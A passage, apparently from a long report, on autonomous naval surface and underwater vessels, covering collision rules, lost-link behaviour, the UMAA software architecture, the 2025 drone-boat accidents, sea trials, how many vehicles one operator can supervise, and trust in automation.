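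Standing on is also difficult. A stand-on vessel may act once it is apparent that the other vessel is not giving way, and must act once the other vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. An officer judges both moments from the other ship's size, its movements and perhaps a radio call. A program needs a threshold for each, and a threshold that works when the other ship is a ferry would be too late for a loaded tanker that needs several minutes to turn.

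The software has to store how an encounter began, because a vessel that starts to overtake another must keep clear until it is well past, even if the angle between them changes so that the encounter looks like a crossing. *Autonomous COLREGS Modes and Velocity Functions* (Benjamin, 2017) assigns a separate avoidance behaviour to each contact and determines which COLREGs mode applies to it. This lets the boat give way to one vessel while overtaking another, although the solver still has to find one course that suits both.

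Other duties depend on recognising the kind of vessel encountered. A motor vessel must generally keep clear of a sailing boat, a vessel engaged in fishing or one that cannot manoeuvre. Crews can tell these apart by their lights, the shapes they hoist and what they are doing. A USV that misclassifies a trawler as an ordinary motor vessel might wrongly stand on, or pass a safe distance behind the hull but run through the nets. In fog, when vessels cannot see each other, no vessel has the right to stand on. The rules require a lookout by hearing as well as sight, so a USV needs microphones and software that can recognise a foghorn.

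Human crews also break the COLREGs. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* (Eriksen, Bitar and Breivik, 2019) describes software that deals with this in three layers: the top layer plans an energy-saving route, the middle layer adjusts it for moving vessels and the COLREGs, and the bottom layer handles emergencies. The system avoided collisions in all three simulated scenarios, which included vessels that ignored the rules. The design is good because an emergency manoeuvre does not have to wait for a new route, but three simulations cover very little of what crews do at sea.

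### Changing the mission plan

Avoiding a ship takes minutes, whereas a mission plan covers hours or days. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) describes a UUV that compares its actual and expected times after each waypoint. If it is late, it can find a new route, reorder its tasks or change their priorities. A less autonomous vehicle can plan a path and avoid obstacles but needs an operator to rearrange the tasks.

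Suppose a UUV has to visit three sites and then reach its recovery ship, with four legs of 5.4 km each and a battery that lasts five hours. At 1.5 metres per second, the trip takes four hours. If a current slows the vehicle to one metre per second, the trip takes six hours, and the vehicle runs out of power before it reaches the ship. Skipping one site might save a leg and shorten the trip to four and a half hours.

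The vehicle can do this arithmetic easily, but people have to tell it before launch which site matters least and how much battery to keep in reserve. Atyabi and colleagues point out that currents are hard to forecast, so a vehicle that plans too tightly may have to change its plan repeatedly. If nobody notices that the vehicle has dropped a site, a commander may think the seabed there is clear of mines, and if the vehicle goes missing, rescuers may search along a route it has abandoned.

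### When the link is lost

Being out of contact is normal for a submerged UUV but exceptional for a supervised USV, whose designers must first decide how long a silence counts as a lost link. If the limit is 30 seconds, a boat travelling at 40 knots will cover about 620 metres before the lost-link behaviour begins. A much shorter limit would trigger that behaviour every time a wave blocked the antenna.

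After that, the boat has four basic options.

An unmanned boat that loses its link can continue its mission. This makes sense when an enemy is likely to jam the link, since otherwise jamming alone could stop the boat. The company Scientific Systems tested nine boats together in August 2025, with one remote operator who set the mission's rules and intent, according to Seapower's *Advanced Software Enables Coordinated, Autonomous Execution of Complex Maritime Operations*. The boats share decisions instead of following a leader, so their plans can continue when communications fail, the company says in Seapower's *Scientific Systems Autonomy Software Achieves a Major Milestone*. But while the link is down, nobody can cancel an order that has become wrong, which may happen if a friendly ship enters the area or a ceasefire begins. For armed boats, this raises separate questions about the use of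 force.

A boat that loses its link can hold its position and wait. This gives operators time to restore the link and keeps the boat where they expect it to be. But if a jammer covers the area, the boat may wait until its fuel runs out. A boat circling in one place is also easy to find and capture, and it may block a shipping lane.

A boat that loses its link can return to its base or to a place where the link worked. This saves the boat if the problem is local, but an enemy who follows it may find the ship that launched it. The ship may also have moved. If an outage affects a whole group, many boats could head for the same point at once, so each needs its own route and arrival time.

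Finally, the boat can stop its engines. In a crowded harbour or during a test this is often the safest choice, because a boat without power can do only limited damage. At sea, however, it becomes an obstacle, as about two dozen boats did in the Starlink outage of August 2025. A one-knot current would carry it nearly two kilometres in an hour. The COLREGs normally require a vessel that cannot manoeuvre to show special lights or shapes, but they exempt vessels under 12 metres long. Other crews may therefore not know that a small USV has stopped working.

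No single response to a lost link suits a whole voyage. A boat could reasonably stop if it is in harbour, but in open water hold for ten minutes and then return by a route its operators chose in advance. It needs to know its position to follow this plan, and an enemy who jams its communications may also jam GPS.

### UMAA and the connections between programs

Switching between these behaviours can involve software from several companies. The US Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA) sets out how the programs aboard a USV or UUV exchange information. In 2018, the Navy's unmanned maritime programme office set up a team to develop it, according to Seapower's *Navy Requests Information for Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture*.

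The reason was largely cost. Wilhelm (2023), in *PEO USC Science and Technology Directorate Portfolio and UMAA Overview*, explains that the Navy was developing a separate solution for each combination of vehicle, mission, payload and control system. For a single mission, five vehicles, four payloads and three control systems could make 60 combinations. With common interfaces, developers would have to adapt only those 12 components.

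UMAA separates the vehicle controller, which runs the engines and rudder, from the payloads and from the mission autonomy, which chooses what the vehicle does. The government owns the interface standard, and companies compete to supply the parts (Rothgeb, 2020). UMAA covers only onboard functions, including how vehicles work with each other. The operator's screens and commands belong to a separate project, the Common Control System.

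Inside the vehicle, programs publish and receive messages over a shared data connection, much as in MOOS. Wilhelm's example messages include the vehicle's position, battery status, nearby contacts, and commands to follow waypoints, hold station or drift. There is also a command for the bell, whistle and gong that the COLREGs require on some vessels.

This separation can make a vehicle safer. Independent parts can check each other, so a vehicle controller could block a command to start the engines in harbour. The Navy can also replace the mission software without rewriting the engine controls, and test a collision-avoidance program once before using it on several hulls. But a fault in a shared program will affect every vehicle that uses it.

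The connections between programs can also fail. If one program sends a speed of 10 in metres per second and another reads it as knots, the boat will travel at about half the intended speed. Precise definitions prevent this mistake, but it is harder to decide what should happen when messages stop. If the autonomy software crashes, the engine controller might stop the boat or keep following the last order, and the safer choice depends on where the boat is. Designers also have to decide which order takes priority when the operator's conflicts with the autonomy software's. Wilhelm warns that UMAA is not "plug and play", and that making its services work together fully takes engineering beyond the standard.

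Schiavone writes in *Empowering Low-Cost, High-Impact Autonomous Solutions for U.S. Navy Operations* that developing compliant vehicles could add substantial costs for the government. To reduce these costs, MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, built a prototype from open-source software and commercial hardware, and used it to control a commercial boat at a Navy exercise in Michigan in July 2024.

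### The two accidents off California

Both of the Navy's 2025 accidents involved boats that depended on separate vehicle and autonomy systems. A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that the causes included communication failures between onboard systems and outside autonomy software.

On 23 June, support boats were towing several USVs out of Channel Islands Harbor when one accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. The Navy's preliminary investigation found that the USV had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy halted the activity to review safety but did not say whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

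According to a later account in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), the USV was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a small boat built by BlackSea and running autonomy software from L3Harris. Its engine was supposed to stay in neutral, with the autonomy switched off, until the boat was well out to sea. But an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company.

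Once autonomy was on, the software tried to keep the USV at least 80 metres from every other object. The USV was tied to a towboat in a harbour, so this was presumably impossible. It sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side until the towboat capsized. The towboat's captain had no way to take control of the USV. The USV then turned back towards the capsized boat, for reasons that remain unclear, and another captain steered between the USV and the man in the water. The incident took about three minutes.

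The 80-metre rule was probably sensible in open water, but it was dangerous that one mistaken message could activate it during a tow. Afterwards, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. These are good fixes for this accident, because a message from the dock can't operate the button and a towboat captain can see whether autonomy is on. They would not help if the autonomy software failed at sea.

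The other accident happened in July, when a boat stalled during a test and another hit it while officials were trying to fix a software problem. Jeans reports that the boats came from Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the stalled boat by sight as a Corsair and the other as a GARC. In the video, the GARC approaches at high speed from the Corsair's starboard side, hits a wave, rides over the Corsair's foredeck and appears to continue on course.

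A stationary boat in daylight should be one of the easier contacts to avoid, but the fault could lie in almost any step of the control cycle. The GARC may not have detected the Corsair, or its software may have issued an order to turn that never reached the engines and rudder. It may also have relied on position reports that the Corsair stopped sending when it stalled. It is not clear from the public accounts which of these happened.

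After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to Jeans. The timing suggests concern about the software, but neither the unit nor the company explained the decision. The fixes Manson describes relate to the June accident, except for an agreement that rival companies would share safety lessons.

### Trials at sea

The Navy had announced a more successful test of small USVs shortly before these accidents. Defence Blog's *US Navy tests drone boat swarm* reports that eight prototypes operated together with "minimal human input" using Leviathan, a Navy software package. Jeans dates what appears to be the same announcement to April 2025. Leviathan combines the Common Control System, ATR, other perception software and autonomy software that complies with version 6.0 of UMAA. The Navy said Leviathan would let one operator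 manage several boats.

The report comes from the office that ran the programme. It omits the test's duration, distance and number of nearby vessels. It also omits how many operators took part and how often they stepped in, so "minimal" could mean one command at the start or a correction every few minutes. The test is reasonable evidence that the software could run on eight boats together, but weak evidence that it could keep them safe in traffic.

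HII delivered two Watcher boats, a version of its Romulus-25, and tested them on a more difficult task at sea in December 2025 under a Defense Innovation Unit contract for the Marine Corps. Marine Technology News' *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026) carries HII's announcement, which lists company demonstrations, government-led autonomy assessments and tests in degraded conditions. The announcement quotes a Defense Innovation Unit memorandum saying the boat had shown it was suitable for crossing hundreds of miles, waiting in an assigned area and then sprinting to intercept an uncooperative vessel.

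During an interception, the boat has to close on one vessel that is trying to escape while avoiding all the others, so a tracking error that swaps two contacts could send it at speed towards the wrong one. The government's involvement makes this better evidence than a company demonstration alone. However, the announcement does not state the number of interceptions, the success rate or what the operators did, and "degraded" could refer to poor communications, bad weather or both.

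The longest of the three trials was the voyage of a T38 Devil Ray, a 38-foot catamaran built by MARTAC and owned by the Navy's Point Mugu Sea Range. MARTAC (2026) reported in May that the boat had spent 192 hours at sea and gone out to about 400 nautical miles off California without an escort. It averaged just over four knots, which over that time comes to about 800 nautical miles, roughly the distance out and back. For two days it ran on one engine at a time to save fuel while holding its assigned position and collecting data.

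The accounts differ on the weather. MARTAC gives average waves of 1.5 to 4 feet, with some reaching 10 feet. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Mission Shows Promise of Autonomous Boats for Pacific Ops*, Spencer Holloway, who runs the range's Future Capabilities Office, described typical swells of seven to eight feet. Either way, the voyage is good evidence that the boat and its engines can keep working for eight days. MARTAC also says it confirmed a range of more than 2,400 nautical miles, but it must have extrapolated that figure, since the boat travelled only about a third as far.

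DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, designed a larger vessel, Defiant, to spend up to a year at sea without human intervention. In September 2025 the ship travelled another 1,000 nautical miles autonomously. It then spent the winter in port while engineers made changes to improve its reliability.

The evidence on the T38's collision avoidance is weaker. MARTAC says the boat steered around "multiple" stationary and moving contacts, and that this further demonstrated compliance with the COLREGs. A few safe passes in open ocean cannot show compliance, particularly when MARTAC does not give the number of contacts, the closest distances or the kinds of encounter. Holloway said the Navy was looking at how safely and predictably the boat manoeuvred and how accurately it tracked other vessels, but gave no results.

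MARTAC calls the mission "completely autonomous", while Holloway says the boat was under "remote supervisory control", but a boat under such control can still steer itself. The T38 can use Starlink and other satellite links, according to Shephard's *SOF Week 2026* (2026), so operators could have helped even 400 miles out. None of these accounts records how often they did, so the boat may have needed no help during the 192 hours, or someone may have corrected it every day.

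## The operator's task of supervising one vehicle or many

How often an operator has to step in largely determines how many boats they can supervise. If the T38 needed one correction a day, its operator could watch many other boats, but not if it needed one every ten minutes. The US Navy wants its Leviathan software to let one operator manage several boats, and Scientific Systems tested nine boats with a single remote operator in August 2025.

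### Steering, approving and supervising by exception

In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues reproduce a scale of control from a European Defence Agency group. The scale's middle four levels cover most of what an operator of an unmanned vessel might do.

| Level | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Operated | Makes every decision and steers over the link | The vessel gets no new commands |
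| Directed | Approves or rejects actions that the vessel suggests | The vessel does not take the action |
| Delegated | Can veto an action within a set time | The vessel takes the action |
| Monitored | Watches reports of what the vessel has done | The vessel carries on |

A person who steers a boat has little attention left for a second one, but usually knows what the boat is doing and why. Someone who approves actions can leave the boat alone between requests, but at each request has to work out again where the boat is, what its sensors have found and what else it could do. Supervising by exception requires the fewest actions. It can still be difficult, because the operator has to spot a wrong decision among many right ones.

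When a vessel can act unless its operator vetoes the action, an unused veto does not prove that the operator agreed. The log is the same whether the operator checked the action or was looking at another screen.

### The fan-out estimate

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* defines fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate at once, and estimates it from two times. Neglect time ($NT$) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time ($IT$) is how long the operator needs to restore that performance.

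$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Suppose each vehicle can work unattended for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. While one vehicle works by itself, the operator has time to help five others, so one operator can supervise an estimated six vehicles.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle spends waiting for help ($WT$):

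$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If each vehicle waits 3 minutes before it gets its 2 minutes of help, the estimate falls from six vehicles to three. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help.

Cummings and Mitchell present even the lower figure as an upper limit, not a prediction. They cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example without waiting, each vehicle takes up 2 minutes of the operator's time in every 12. Four vehicles would keep the operator busy 67% of the time and five 83%, while six would leave no time to rest or think ahead. Four would therefore be a more sensible limit than six, even if no vehicle had to wait.

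The original formula assumes that vehicles ask for help one at a time, and that the operator responds at once and always attends to the vehicle that needs it. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) points out that these assumptions cannot hold in practice. The formula also treats the vehicles as identical. An operator who switches from a UAV's camera to a UUV's sonar contacts needs time to adjust, and may confuse the two. Man and Persson describe "carryover effects", in which an operator attributes information about one vessel to another.

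Neither version of the formula measures how well the mission goes. An operator might keep six boats above the minimum standard and still find fewer mines than with four boats and more time for each. Nehme and Cummings describe an alternative that weighs missed targets against the cost of running more aircraft, which gives a range of good team sizes instead of a maximum.

### When several vehicles need help at once

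The estimate is least reliable when many vehicles need help at once. If all six vehicles in the example request help at the same moment, the first gets it immediately, but the last waits 10 minutes. A boat travelling at 10 knots would cover about three kilometres in that time.

This is likely to happen at sea, because fog, jamming or a busy shipping lane can create problems for every boat in the area at once. When Starlink failed in August 2025, about two dozen boats lost their connections together. If one operator had to spend two minutes on each of 24 boats after such an outage, the last boat would wait 46 minutes. A navy that sets its staffing by the average workload will therefore have too few operators when it needs them most, unless the boats can wait safely.

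Better autonomy should help by lengthening neglect time, but it can also lengthen waiting time. If neglect time in the example rose to 30 minutes, fan-out would be 16 with no waiting, but only 4 if the operator had so little to do that each problem went unnoticed for 8 minutes.

### Twelve people and four simulated aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of waiting with 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated UAVs on a mission to attack air defences. They did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that called for a change of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of four displays:

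- a text table of the schedule
- a coloured timeline of the schedule
- a timeline that also highlighted busy periods and recommended changes
- a timeline with software that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

The researchers found that aircraft waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed a problem, 82 seconds while the operator worked out and sent a solution, and 35 seconds in a queue behind another aircraft. Failure to notice problems was by far the largest cause of delay and accounted for 72% of the waiting time in the busier sessions.

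Adding these waits cut the fan-out estimates for the busier sessions by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. An estimate of six aircraft would fall to between two and four. The estimates fell least for the display with the 30-second veto, so automating the most urgent steps reduced the effect of the waits but did not remove it.

The display that recommended changes did badly in the busier sessions. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Following its advice to fix one conflict also sometimes created another. Only three people used each display, so one unusual participant could have changed the ranking. The experiment is therefore better evidence that waiting matters than that one display is best.

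### Navy sailors with one or two USVs

The most relevant naval experiment, reported in *Unmanned Surface Vehicle Human-Computer Interface for Amphibious Operations* (Osga, McWilliams and colleagues, 2013), tested 32 enlisted US Navy personnel in a simulator. Most belonged to detachments that the Navy had chosen to operate USVs, and 20 had driven one. Each took one or two USVs from a ship to an operating area, reported waypoints and contacts, responded to alarms and avoided other vessels. A facilitator recorded whether the sailor took the correct action at each event.

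The team first used the Navy's existing control display, adapted to show a second boat, and then redesigned it.

| Display | USVs | Sailors | All tasks correct | Collision avoidance correct | Alarm response correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 1 | 4 | 86% | 83% | 58% |
| Existing | 2 | 6 | 65% | 50% | 33% or 38% |
| Final redesign | 2 | 10 | 89% | Slightly under 84% | 95% |

The report gives two figures for alarm response with two boats on the existing display, but by either figure, adding one boat made the sailors much worse at the tasks that mattered most for safety. Osga and colleagues concluded that one person could not safely operate several boats with the existing display.

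The redesign helped a great deal. It put the forward video on the main screen, drew contacts over it and replaced many mouse clicks with a game controller. The final version also announced alarms aloud. Sailors supervising two boats with this display did about as well overall as sailors supervising one boat with the old display.

They still missed half of the difficult collision problems, in which the other vessel appeared on video but not on radar. They avoided every collision when both radar and video showed the vessel. The briefing had warned them that one boat's radar was unreliable, but many stopped watching that boat's video when an alarm distracted them. Two sailors saw the obstacle but took no action because the radar did not confirm it.

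These results are reason for concern about giving one sailor two remotely controlled boats, but they do not provide a precise error rate. The groups were small, and different sailors used each display. The statistical tests also treated each task as independent even though every sailor performed many, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The simulated boats had no obstacle-avoidance software, so their neglect time was very short. A sailor supervising boats that follow the COLREGs by themselves should be able to handle more of them, as long as that software works.

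### Supervising three or six autonomous ships

Studies of civilian ships come closer to this kind of supervision. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 gamers and navigators in a simulator. Participants watched one vessel or three for 5 or 30 minutes, then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event, some with a decision-support system. Participants did worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. Neither group did better overall, which suggests that a navy could recruit operators who aren't navigators, though a short simulation doesn't test everything a navigator knows.

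*Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that workload was higher with three ships than with one. In *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, Arholm (2019) described a smaller experiment in which 13 people with maritime experience monitored one, three or six vessels. Those with three or six reported a heavier workload and a poorer grasp of what was happening than those with one. Arholm concluded that the control centre's display could not properly support anyone supervising more than one vessel.

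MUNIN, a European research project on autonomous ships, suggested a higher number of six ships per operator. According to Arholm, the operator would look closely at each ship for five minutes and then watch all six for half an hour, so each ship would get five minutes of close attention every hour. MUNIN's report did not explain how it arrived at six, and marked the results as inconclusive.

One person can supervise many more vehicles on land, at least for short periods. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied field exercises that DARPA ran at US Army urban training sites. In the last exercise, which had more than 100 vehicles, software estimated each commander's workload from body-worn sensors. The estimate often rose above the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the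 missions, according to Oregon State University.

A commander can handle so many robots by giving orders to groups instead of helping each robot in turn, so the simple fan-out formula does not really apply. Other people also did much of the work. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a five-role team in the same DARPA programme, including an engineer who monitored the robots' health and field staff who deployed and maintained them. A ship would need some of these people too, and a USV that breaks down 50 miles away is much harder to reach than a small robot in a training village.

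Nearly all the evidence on supervising several vessels comes from simulators, where collisions do no harm and sessions usually include a planned incident within an hour. *The Evaluation for Usability Methods of Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (2025) warns that researchers still know little about how people use USVs in the field. In the simulator studies, performance or workload consistently gets worse when one person supervises three vessels instead of one, but these studies do not establish how many vessels one person can safely supervise in a navy.

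### When an approval is empty

A human in the loop is a useful safeguard only if the operator can realistically say no. Operators can't do that if they have too little time to think, too little information to disagree or too many requests to consider properly.

The time available has to exceed the sum of the delays:

$$t_{\text{available}} > t_{\text{link}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{respond}}$$

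Here $t_{\text{link}}$ includes the time to send the data to the operator and the answer back. Lynch and colleagues note that processing the sensor data also takes time, which leaves even less for the decision.

Suppose an alert operator who already knows the situation takes 10 seconds to notice a request, 20 to understand it and 5 to respond. The table applies these illustrative figures to a USV on a high-orbit satellite link and a UUV 3 km away on an acoustic link of 5,000 bits per second.

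| Request | Time available | Link and data transfer | Operator's time, including any queue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USV asks to turn for a crossing ship | 100 s | 0.5 s | 35 s | 64 s to spare |
| Same request, behind two others | 100 s | 0.5 s | 105 s | 6 s too late |
| USV asks to avoid an object it detected late | 20 s | 0.5 s | 35 s | 16 s too late |
| UUV sends a 200 kB image and asks to inspect a contact | 600 s | 324 s | 35 s | 241 s to spare |

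For the USV, the satellite delay is small compared with the time a person needs. A faster satellite link would not bring either of the late answers in on time, but a second operator could do so for the one held up in the queue. For the UUV, sending the image takes most of the time. The vehicle can wait for the answer if it circles nearby, but on a straight course at 1.5 metres per second it would travel more than 500 metres before the answer arrived.

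Shortening $t_{\text{understand}}$ is the easiest way to meet a deadline, but it can easily make the approval worthless. An operator who presses "approve" in two seconds has probably checked only that there is a request. If an action cannot wait 20 seconds, letting the software act within limits that people set beforehand is more honest than requiring an approval that nobody has time to consider.

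An operator can also receive too little information. If a UUV sends only a position, the label "mine" and a score of 0.9, the operator has almost no basis for disagreeing. A small sonar clip would give the operator something to judge, even if it took longer to send.

Even without a deadline, an operator who receives too many requests may review them only cursorily. The mine survey described earlier produced about 110 alerts, of which fewer than one in eleven was a mine. At 35 seconds each, checking them would take more than an hour, and an operator supervising four vehicles that each produced as many alerts would need over four hours. An operator who dismissed every alert without looking would be right about ten times out of eleven but would miss every mine.

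A navy could check whether operators are approving requests without reviewing them by recording how long they spend on each request and how often they refuse. During exercises, it could also insert some requests that an attentive operator should reject. A low refusal rate alone is weak evidence, because the vehicle's recommendations may be good. But if operators also approve the bad test requests, the approval step isn't working. For weapons, the rules on the use of force add further requirements.

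### Boredom on long watches

Researchers often divide situation awareness into noticing what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Operators can lose it when they have too much or too little to do.

In an experiment described by MIT News, participants supervised four simulated UAVs in four-hour shifts. They created search tasks, labelled targets as hostile or friendly and ordered attacks on the hostile ones. Researchers filmed them and noted when they turned away from the screen. The participant with the highest score also paid the most attention.

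Arholm recounts a 1950 experiment in which people watched a clock for moments when its hand skipped a second, and became much worse at noticing them after about 30 minutes. In the study by Veitch and colleagues, watching for 30 minutes instead of five affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. This is only mildly reassuring, because their longest watch ended at about the point where performance on the clock task began to fall, and a naval watch lasts hours.

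Shorter watches and regular changes of task would help, but they need more people and so reduce the savings that led navies to want high fan-out. MUNIN suggested a chain of control centres around the world so that operators would work only in daylight. A navy with bases in several time zones could do the same in peacetime, but the arrangement would depend on long-distance links and smooth handovers between centres.

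### Taking over from the vehicle

Boredom matters most when the operator suddenly has to take control. Zhang and Xu (2025) reviewed 100 studies relevant to autonomous ships and found that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

*Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) explains why the moment automation fails is a bad time to involve a person. Automation tends to fail quickly and in complicated situations. The operator has not been following events, may have little recent practice and may have another main job. On a warship, the failure may coincide with battle damage. Frizell and Weir therefore advise designers to avoid, where possible, having a person monitor the automation constantly, or having the automation run alone in some conditions and hand over to a person in others.

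The argument is persuasive for a crewed ship that has just been hit, but navies cannot easily apply it to USVs. Few USVs can yet handle every situation alone, and steering each one by hand would give up the benefits of autonomy. A USV can often stop or hold position while an operator catches up, which is an advantage over a crewed warship. Designers can also have it warn the operator well before it reaches its limits, explain the problem and keep control until the operator confirms the takeover. None of this helps if the software that should give the warning has failed.

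Adding people does not guarantee a good response either. Lynch and colleagues analyse the crash of a Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance UAV, during a landing attempt in Wales in June 2018. Five people were in the control station, including two pilots and an instructor. Lynch and colleagues emphasise situation awareness, clear roles, training and display design. They also cite a review of 68 US military UAV accidents between 2011 and 2014, whose figures imply that errors of judgement and decision made up about a fifth of the causal factors.

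### What the control station should show

A good display should help an operator notice and understand a problem faster. If a boat requests a turn to avoid a ferry, the display could place the request above less urgent ones and mark the boat's planned course on the chart. Beside the request, it could show the ferry's image, its radar track and the predicted closest approach with an uncertainty range. The operator could then check the reasons for the turn before accepting or rejecting it.

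Tests support some of these measures. In the study by Osga and colleagues, alarm response improved from about 65% with one redesigned display to 95% with the other, probably mostly because of spoken alarms. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared visual cues with touch cues. For ground and aerial vehicles, touch cues improved situation awareness without adding workload, whether used alone or with visual cues. However, the participants rated their own awareness, and people can feel well informed while missing something important.

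Ranking alerts matters more as their number grows, because ten simultaneous warnings are hard to handle whether they are spoken or shown as flashing lights. The ranking should depend on how soon each boat needs a response and how much harm a late response would do. A boat 60 seconds from a collision should come before one with a failed camera, even if the camera failed first.

The evidence on recommendations is mixed. Decision support improved performance in the study by Veitch and colleagues, but the recommendations in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment drew operators' attention away from the aircraft. This may be because operators can keep improving a schedule indefinitely, whereas they need help with an urgent event only until it ends. A station should therefore probably limit its advice to decisions the operator needs to make soon.

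An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it is accurate and comes with guidance on what the operator should do. The two sailors who saw an obstacle but waited for radar might have acted if the display had marked the radar as unreliable and the video as sufficient to act on. A confidence score of 60% alone would not have given them that guidance.

Displaying the vehicle's intended next action gives the operator time to object, and displaying its current mode can prevent a mistaken command. After the towing accident of June 2025, engineers made the boats display their mode prominently for people nearby, and remote operators need the same information. When several boats share one screen, the display must also show which one the controls will move. Osga and colleagues used a purple border for one boat and an orange border for the other.

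Alerts cannot help with a failure that the software does not detect. Arholm describes a 12-person maritime experiment by Pazouki and colleagues in which the automation failed without setting off an alarm. Of the participants with no specific training for this, all but one missed the failure.

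## Trust in effectiveness and how it is tested

An operator who cannot check everything a vehicle does has to decide how far to rely on it. That decision should depend on how often the vehicle fails. Operators rarely know this, so they go by experience, reputation and what the display shows. Psychologists have measured, mostly in laboratories, how well people judge such systems, while navies have tried to find out how often the vehicles fail.

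### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review on which much later research draws, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a label without opening the image. A sailor may trust the recognition software but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it and use it anyway because 110 contacts are waiting. Researchers therefore can't tell from a questionnaire about trust what an operator will do.

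Calibrated trust matches the machine's trustworthiness. Lee and See add that trust also needs resolution, meaning that it changes when the machine's capability changes. If a UUV detects 95% of mines on sand but only 60% among rocks, an operator who trusts it almost equally in both places has poor resolution, even if that trust is right on average. Trust also needs specificity, so confidence in a USV's steering should not extend to its labelling of mines.

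According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a machine on its performance, the process by which it works and the purpose its designers had in mind. An operator might know that a UUV found 19 of 20 dummy mines, that it looks for an echo with a shadow behind it, and that its designers built it for flat, sandy seabeds. The last two facts would give the operator reason to doubt the vehicle on a rocky seabed before it had missed anything there.

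The survey *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017) describes a tactical game in which people supervised an unmanned ground vehicle in a reconnaissance platoon. They learned to trust the vehicle even when its competence was low, as long as it behaved consistently. Such trust is reasonable if people rely on the vehicle only for what it does well, since a predictable weakness is easier to work around, but it is dangerous if they mistake consistency for competence.

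Operators chosen for their suspicion of automation would not necessarily catch more of its failures. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53% of its failures, while low scorers detected 19%.

### Over-reliance and disuse at sea

Over-reliance means depending on a system for more than it can do. Suppose a minehunter's software has been right for three weeks whenever the operator checked, so the operator stops checking. The software then labels a half-buried mine as a rock, and the operator accepts the label. In a well-known real case from 1995, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for a day or more without the crew intervening, then ran aground.

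Disuse is the opposite error. An example would be a commander sending divers into a minefield that a capable UUV could have searched. Real cases are hard to identify because nobody investigates a mission that a vehicle didn't carry out. Adesanya and Shivashankar, in *Trust and Understandability in Autonomous and Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, a 2019 thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, link the military's slow adoption of autonomous USVs to distrust. However, they modelled how adoption spreads rather than observing commanders. The GAO report on robotic systems instead attributed slow progress to changes in leadership and competition for money. A commander may also be right to refuse to use an untested vehicle.

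The Naval Research Advisory Committee's *How Autonomy Can Transform Naval Operations* (2012) says that operators will hesitate to depend on a vehicle if they doubt it will last a whole deployment, so a shortage of spare parts can leave a good vehicle unused.

Both errors are harder to correct when the vehicle is out of contact. Johnson (2016), in *Using a Functional Architecture to Identify Human-Automation Trust Needs and Design Requirements*, starts from a naval helicopter that flies beyond radio range of its ship. When it comes back into range, its crew reports in a format the ship expects and can mention any doubts. A UAV doing the same job would have to supply this information itself. Johnson therefore works out what people need to know about each of the UAV's functions before anyone designs its displays. This order is sensible, but the UAV is hypothetical, so the thesis provides requirements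 without evidence that they improve reliance.

### An experiment with sonar images

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment closest to naval mine hunting. Seventy university students looked for mines in sonar images. The researchers had digitally inserted a mine into half the images. For part of the session, ATR software drew a box around anything it classified as a mine.

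The software judged 83% of the images correctly at both settings, but the researchers varied the kind of mistakes it made. At one setting, it raised a false alarm on 12% of the empty images and missed 22% of the mines. At the other, it raised a false alarm on 24% of the empty images and missed 10% of the mines. Only one of the two groups of students knew which setting to expect.

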